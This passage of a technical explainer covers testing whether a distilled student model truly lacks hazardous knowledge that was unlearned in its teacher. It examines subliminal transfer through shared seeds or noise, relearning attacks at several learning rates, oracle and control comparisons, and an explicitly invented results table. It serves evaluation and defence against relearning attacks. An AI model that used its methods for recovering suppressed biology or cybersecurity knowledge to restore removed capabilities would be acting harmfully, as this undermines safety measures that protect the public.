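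A student with random weights is even less developed than one at 2,000 steps, so it would probably be insensitive to this kind of signal at first. But in Unlearn-and-Distill, the student trains on the teacher's outputs for as long as the original model took to pretrain, so it could become sensitive with most of the run still ahead. The experiment with the 2,000-step student also tested preferences that the teacher acquired after pretraining, which a barely trained student may not be able to represent. For both reasons, its result is weak evidence that hidden signals won't pass knowledge to a student that starts from random weights.

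An independent seed is still the better choice, because it takes no extra work and avoids the case in which transfer is strongest in theory. If the student has the teacher's architecture, the developer should compare the actual weights before training rather than rely on the recorded seed. Tang and colleagues found that some publicly released Pythia models that were supposed to have different weight seeds did not, so they had to train new models for the comparison.

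Lee and colleagues' results can't show how much the seed matters, because their paper doesn't say whether the random students shared their teachers' seed.

### Noised copies

UNDO's student is a shrunken and noised copy of the teacher, so it doesn't fit either case exactly. If this damage is slight, the theorem applies with the damage in place of Δ, and the first step can't point away from the teacher's final weights. Distillation could then restore any stored knowledge that still affects the outputs on the distillation text. This argument no longer holds when the shrinking is heavy.

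Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that adding noise to the weights increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. They used Gaussian noise with a spread equal to 10% of each weight matrix's own spread in Gemma and 15% in Llama, and repeated the experiment with ten seeds. As in the original experiments, the students learned animal preferences from number lists.

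However, Hadley and Gultepe used the same noised model as both teacher and student. They attribute the stronger transfer to the additional accidental connections that the two models shared because of the noise. UNDO adds noise only to the student, which gives it accidental connections that the teacher lacks. By the same explanation, this should weaken transfer, if it has any effect. Hadley and Gultepe say they didn't test different noise for the two models, so their result is not evidence that UNDO makes a student more receptive.

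Brockers and colleagues added noise to the student alone, but only to its output layer. In their theory, the average alignment between the student's and teacher's changes falls to at most 1/√(1 + r²) of its former value, where r is the size of the noise relative to the original output weights. Noise as large as the weights would reduce it to at most about 71%. With enough noise, a student's step can point away from the teacher's change.

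At UNDO's main setting, an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, the noise is about 0.15 times as large as what remains of the teacher's weights. The formula would then allow an alignment of up to 99% of the original. This figure is only a rough guide, because the formula comes from a small network and covers neither shrinking nor noise in the hidden layers. It still suggests that UNDO's noise alone is too weak to turn a copy into an unrelated model. But the best evidence that hidden signals don't defeat UNDO is that Lee and colleagues' most damaged students resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data.

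### Testing whether suppressed knowledge passes this way

No published experiment seems to test whether knowledge that a teacher suppresses can reach a student through unrelated outputs. Lee and colleagues' English and Korean models would suit such a test:

1. Train one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, both from the same random seed. Unlearn Korean in the first.
2. Use each as a teacher, and distil it on English text into one student with the teachers' seed and one with an independent seed.
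3. Remove Korean tokens from the text and from the loss, so that the students can't learn Korean from the teacher's probabilities for Korean words.
4. Run the same relearning attack on all four students.

The English-only teacher's students show how fast a student picks up Korean when its teacher had none to pass on. If the unlearned teacher's student learned Korean faster than the English-only teacher's student only with the shared seed, the shared weights would be carrying suppressed knowledge. If it learned faster with both seeds, either an independent start doesn't block the signal or some ordinary leakage survived the third step. If it learned no faster with either seed, the hidden route would be too weak to matter in this setting.

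A fifth student could start from the bilingual model before unlearning and train on the same English text. If it stopped predicting Korean well, that change would have passed to it through English text alone. The relearning attack would then show whether it still knew Korean.

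## How to tell whether a particular student inherited the removal

A developer about to release a student needs to know whether that particular model lacks the knowledge. Asking it questions isn't enough to tell, as the oracle-matching experiment showed with two students whose outputs were almost identical.

The answers can also depend on the question format. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, tried a loss that lowers a model's score for the correct answer. The model could no longer produce the answer on its own, but it could still pick it out in a multiple-choice question.

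Measuring how much the inside of the model has changed isn't enough either, because a large change doesn't guarantee lasting removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared the structural change in 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with how much each recovered in a relearning attack. Versions that had changed more on the target topic tended to recover more of it (rank correlation 0.65).

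### The four models to compare

A relearning attack on the student is more informative when the developer runs the same attack on three other models:

- **The unlearned teacher.**
- **An oracle of the student's size.** Its size should match because larger and smaller models may learn at different speeds.
- **A control student.** It copies the same teacher on the same text for the same number of steps, but starts from different weights that lack the knowledge.

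If the distillation run is long, the control can start from random weights. In a short run, a random control would barely learn English, so it should start from the oracle's weights, which already support general skills and never held the hazardous knowledge. If the student being tested started from random weights, the useful control starts from the original model, as in the oracle-matching experiment.

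For a control that starts without the knowledge, each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What faster relearning by the first model suggests |
|---|---|
| Student and control | The student's starting weights held knowledge that distillation left in place |
| Control and oracle | The teacher's outputs or the distillation text passed on some knowledge |
| Student and oracle | The student fails the test for removal, whatever the cause |
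| Teacher and oracle | The teacher still holds suppressed knowledge, and the attack can reveal it |
| Teacher and student | The student is harder to attack than its teacher, but the cause could be its start, size or training |

Comparing the teacher with the oracle also tests the attack. If the two relearn equally slowly, either the teacher lost the knowledge or the attack is too weak to reveal it.

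### Running the attack

The test needs the following steps:

1. Split the hazardous facts into two groups that give no clues about each other. Sondej and Yang fine-tuned on 80% of the facts and tested the model on the other 20%, so the attack text didn't supply the tested answers.
2. Fix the attack's token budget in advance and publish it. For Korean, Lee and colleagues used about 8 million tokens.
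3. Attack all four models at several learning rates, and test each model at regular intervals.
4. At each interval, record the best score that any learning rate achieved. A high rate may lead early and then damage the model, while a lower one overtakes it.
5. Measure useful skills before and after the attack.
6. Repeat the test with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

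Every model should face the same search for an effective attack. In their biology and cybersecurity tests, Lee and colleagues tried every type of attack on their own method, UNDO, so they couldn't favour it by leaving out the strongest attacks.

Picking the best of many noisy scores makes every model look slightly more vulnerable than it is. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reduces this problem by averaging scores over several rounds of training before picking the highest. It also measures the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which can reveal partial knowledge that a count of correct answers would miss.

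The attacks take little time compared with training an oracle. On Gemma 2 2B, one of Lee and colleagues' relearning runs took eight minutes when they tested the model at only five points.

### Reading the results

The table shows invented results for three students of the same teacher, trained on the same text from different starting weights. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The control started from the oracle's weights.

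| Tokens of attack | Teacher | Oracle | Control | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% | 25% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| 1 million | 52% | 28% | 29% | 28% | 49% | 25% |
| 4 million | 63% | 34% | 35% | 35% | 61% | 26% |
| 8 million | 66% | 41% | 42% | 41% | 65% | 26% |
| General knowledge before the attack | 60% | 61% | 60% | 59% | 60% | 27% |

One way to compare the models is to estimate how many tokens each needs to reach 40%, assuming a straight line between measurements. The oracle needs about 7.4 million.

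- **Student A inherited the removal, as far as this attack can show.** It needs about 7.3 million tokens, almost the same as the oracle.
- **Student B only suppresses the knowledge.** It needs about 0.6 million tokens, while the control needs 6.9 million. Since both copied the same teacher on the same text, B's starting weights are the likely cause.
- **Student C gets no verdict.** It never relearned, but it also scores near chance on general knowledge, like the most heavily shrunken Gemma student. The developer should repair it and repeat the test.

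If the control had relearned as fast as B, the knowledge would probably have come from the teacher's outputs or the distillation text, and different starting weights alone wouldn't have prevented it.

A student that needed 3 million tokens would fall between suppression and removal, so the developer should report that it took 40% as much training as the oracle rather than classify it as either one. Unlike UNDO's robustness ratio, this figure doesn't depend on when the attack ends, although it depends on the choice of 40% as the target.

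### What a relearning test can get wrong

Even Lee and colleagues' oracle reached about 50% accuracy in arithmetic, so a student's score after an attack is hard to interpret without the oracle's score for comparison. Scores from early in the attack are usually the most useful, because a long enough attack brings every working model to a similar score.

Models are harder to compare when they start the attack with different scores. In one experiment in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, models had to forget the dates of twentieth-century events. A model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 46.1% to 64.0% after an attack, and one unlearned by disrupting its internal activity rose from 27.0% to 51.5%. The first model gained less but knew more at the end, because it had forgotten less before the attack. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) plots each model's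 gain from its own starting point, with a retrained model for comparison. Such a plot should also give the starting scores, to show how much each model knew before the attack.

A fairer method is to compare models whose scores match before the attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* saves two models repeatedly during unlearning, attacks every saved version, and compares versions that started with nearly equal scores. In cybersecurity, two versions that started at 23.6% and 23.9% reached 38.9% and 32.6% after the attack. In biology, two that started at about 23% reached 29.6% and 25.4%. The biology result is weak evidence because the scores come from only a fifth of the 144 questions, or about 29, so the 4.2-point difference is little more than one question.

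A developer can also compare a student with an oracle from the point in training where the oracle reached the student's starting score. For example, the oracle in the table reached 34% after 4 million tokens, so the developer can compare a student that starts at 34% with the oracle's progress after that point. If the student improves faster, it probably has knowledge that it wasn't showing. If it improves at the same speed, there is no sign of extra hidden knowledge, but the student still began with more knowledge than an oracle would have.

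Another option is to summarize the whole curve in one number. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* proposes

delay = Σ (eₜ − e_final),

where eₜ is the model's error after t steps of relearning, e_final is the error of a model fully trained on the forget set, and the sum runs over all the steps in the attack. A larger delay is supposed to mean that the model retains less of the forgotten data.

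The delay also depends on the starting error. Suppose fully trained models have a loss of 3.5 on Korean text. One unlearned model starts at 35 and another at 12.5, and at every step each model's excess loss above 3.5 shrinks by a tenth. Over a long attack, their delays are 315 and 90, although both relearn at the same rate. Dividing each delay by the model's starting excess gives 10 for both. The paper's upper bound on the delay, proved for gradient descent on a simple class of loss functions, also grows with the starting loss. The delay depends on the learning algorithm too, so two results are comparable only if the attacks used the same one.

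Damage to useful skills can distort the result in either direction. Sondej and Yang attacked models from 50 unlearning runs and found that when unlearning had raised loss on ordinary text by even 0.1%, attacks mostly reversed the forgetting. They suggest that unlearning had damaged general mechanisms, which an attack could then repair. For example, training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. But a severely damaged model may be unable to relearn anything, as with Student C. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* therefore checks for damage outside the target topic before treating slow recovery as resistance. It also found almost no recovery in models that unlearning had barely changed, since they had little to recover.

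The hardest problem is that an untested attack might work better than the ones tried. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own tests, and their paper describes a defence called TAR that withstood most attacks but failed completely against a few. An attacker who has the original model from before unlearning could train the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal activity. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* calls this a strictly stronger threat, but the attack recovered more than ordinary fine-tuning in only three of six comparable cases. A developer should run both this attack and ordinary fine-tuning, and rescale the weights of a noised student before some attacks.

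Fast relearning under one attack is enough to show that a student kept the knowledge. Slow relearning is weaker evidence, because it supports removal only against the attacks that the developer tried.

### Records of the student's origin

Records can narrow down how the student might have acquired the knowledge and which attacks to try, but they can't show that the knowledge is gone.

| Record | What it helps establish | What it leaves uncertain |
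|---|---|---|
| Random seed, architecture and initialization code | How to regenerate the starting weights | Whether the run really used them |
| Source checkpoint and its pretraining data | Which model the student came from and what that model trained on | Whether a filter missed anything |
| Hash of the starting weights | Whether the saved file has changed | Whether training began from that file |
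| Distillation text, loss function and exact teacher | What the student could have learned during distillation | How much the teacher's outputs leaked |
| Data and settings from all later training | Whether the student trained on hazardous text afterwards | Whether harmless text revived suppressed knowledge |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file will almost certainly change the code. To check that training began from the file, the developer can rerun the first few steps from it and compare the losses with the original log. Hardware may cause small differences, but different starting weights should produce clearly different losses.

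Lee and colleagues' paper lists each student's type of starting weights, distillation text and training settings. These partial records are enough to repeat the experiment with a new randomly initialized student, but not to recreate the original student.

If the records are missing, the developer can still run the relearning test. Fast relearning is evidence that the student didn't inherit the removal, whatever its history. Slow relearning is less reassuring than it would be with good records, because the developer may not know which special attacks to try.

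The student's first logged loss can partly replace the records. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a model with random weights normally starts with a next-token loss of about 12.5. If a student's first logged loss was 3, it almost certainly didn't start from random weights. A first loss of 12.5 is weaker evidence that it did, since a badly damaged copy could start there too.

The developer can also compare the student's weights with those of models it might have come from. A close match between two large sets of weights is strong evidence of a shared origin, but models with a shared origin can still match poorly, because someone can reorder the units in a model's layers without changing its outputs.

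A missing oracle is a bigger problem than a missing seed. The developer can still run Deeb and Roger's test, which doesn't need an oracle, or train the student only on harmless text. A method similar to the second restored nearly all of the forgotten examples in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. A large recovery in either test would be good evidence of suppressed knowledge, but without an oracle, a small recovery wouldn't show that the student relearns as slowly as a model that never had the knowledge.

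### A random student with parts copied from the teacher

Calling a student "randomly initialized" is misleading if the developer copied the teacher's embeddings (the table with a row of numbers for each token) and randomized only the other weights. The embeddings can make up most of a small model's weights, as they do in Lee and colleagues' language model.

In the two-weight toy model, the share of weights a student copies doesn't determine how much knowledge those weights carry. The unlearned teacher is at (0, 4.9). A student that copies only the second weight starts at (0.1, 4.9), and distillation returns it to about (0, 4.9). It keeps the stored knowledge, so an attacker can retrain it in 0.09 units of time. A student that copies only the first weight starts at (0, 0.1) and doesn't keep the stored knowledge, so retraining it takes about 0.98 units.

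To test a student that starts with the teacher's embeddings, the developer can train a control that has the oracle's embeddings and the same random weights everywhere else. If the student relearns faster than the control, the teacher's embeddings probably carried useful knowledge. The same test works for a copied output layer, which could also make subliminal transfer easier by giving the two models compatible outputs. The record should list the origin of each part separately, because a hash of the whole file doesn't show that one table came from another model.

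### A clean student with later training

Later training on unfiltered text can amount to an accidental relearning attack on a clean student. If 1% of a billion tokens cover the hazardous topic, the student trains on 10 million relevant tokens, more than Lee and colleagues used in their Korean relearning attack.

The developer should therefore test both a copy saved right after distillation and the version that will ship. If the saved copy matches the oracle but the final student relearns much faster, something changed during later training. Giving the oracle the same later training can help identify the change. If the oracle and the final student then relearn at the same speed, the knowledge likely came from the text used in that training. If the student is still faster, the training may have revived something that the test of the saved copy missed.

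Repeating the later training without the hazardous documents would separate these explanations more clearly. If the student still regained the knowledge, it probably already had it in hidden form before that training. The developer needs to know which explanation is right to decide whether to fix the distillation or the later data, but either way, the final student has the knowledge and fails as a product.

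### Two students with identical outputs and different histories

Suppose one student started from random weights and another from an unfiltered base, and both give the same answers to every question the developer tries. The developer has more reason to suspect that the second student kept the removed knowledge, but can't conclude from the training records alone that only the first inherited the removal. The developer should attack both students, and add attacks designed for the second one's history.

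If the student that started from random weights relearns the removed knowledge quickly, its record may be wrong, or it may have learned the knowledge from the teacher or from later text. If the student that started from weights containing the knowledge relearns it as slowly as the oracle under a wide range of attacks, its history alone isn't a reason to reject it. Distillation or later training may have erased the knowledge, even though the starting weights made that less likely.

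A student's history is useful because it is evidence about the weights, which are all an attacker has. If two students with different recorded histories have final weight files with the same hash, they are almost certainly the same model, and at least one of the histories is probably wrong.
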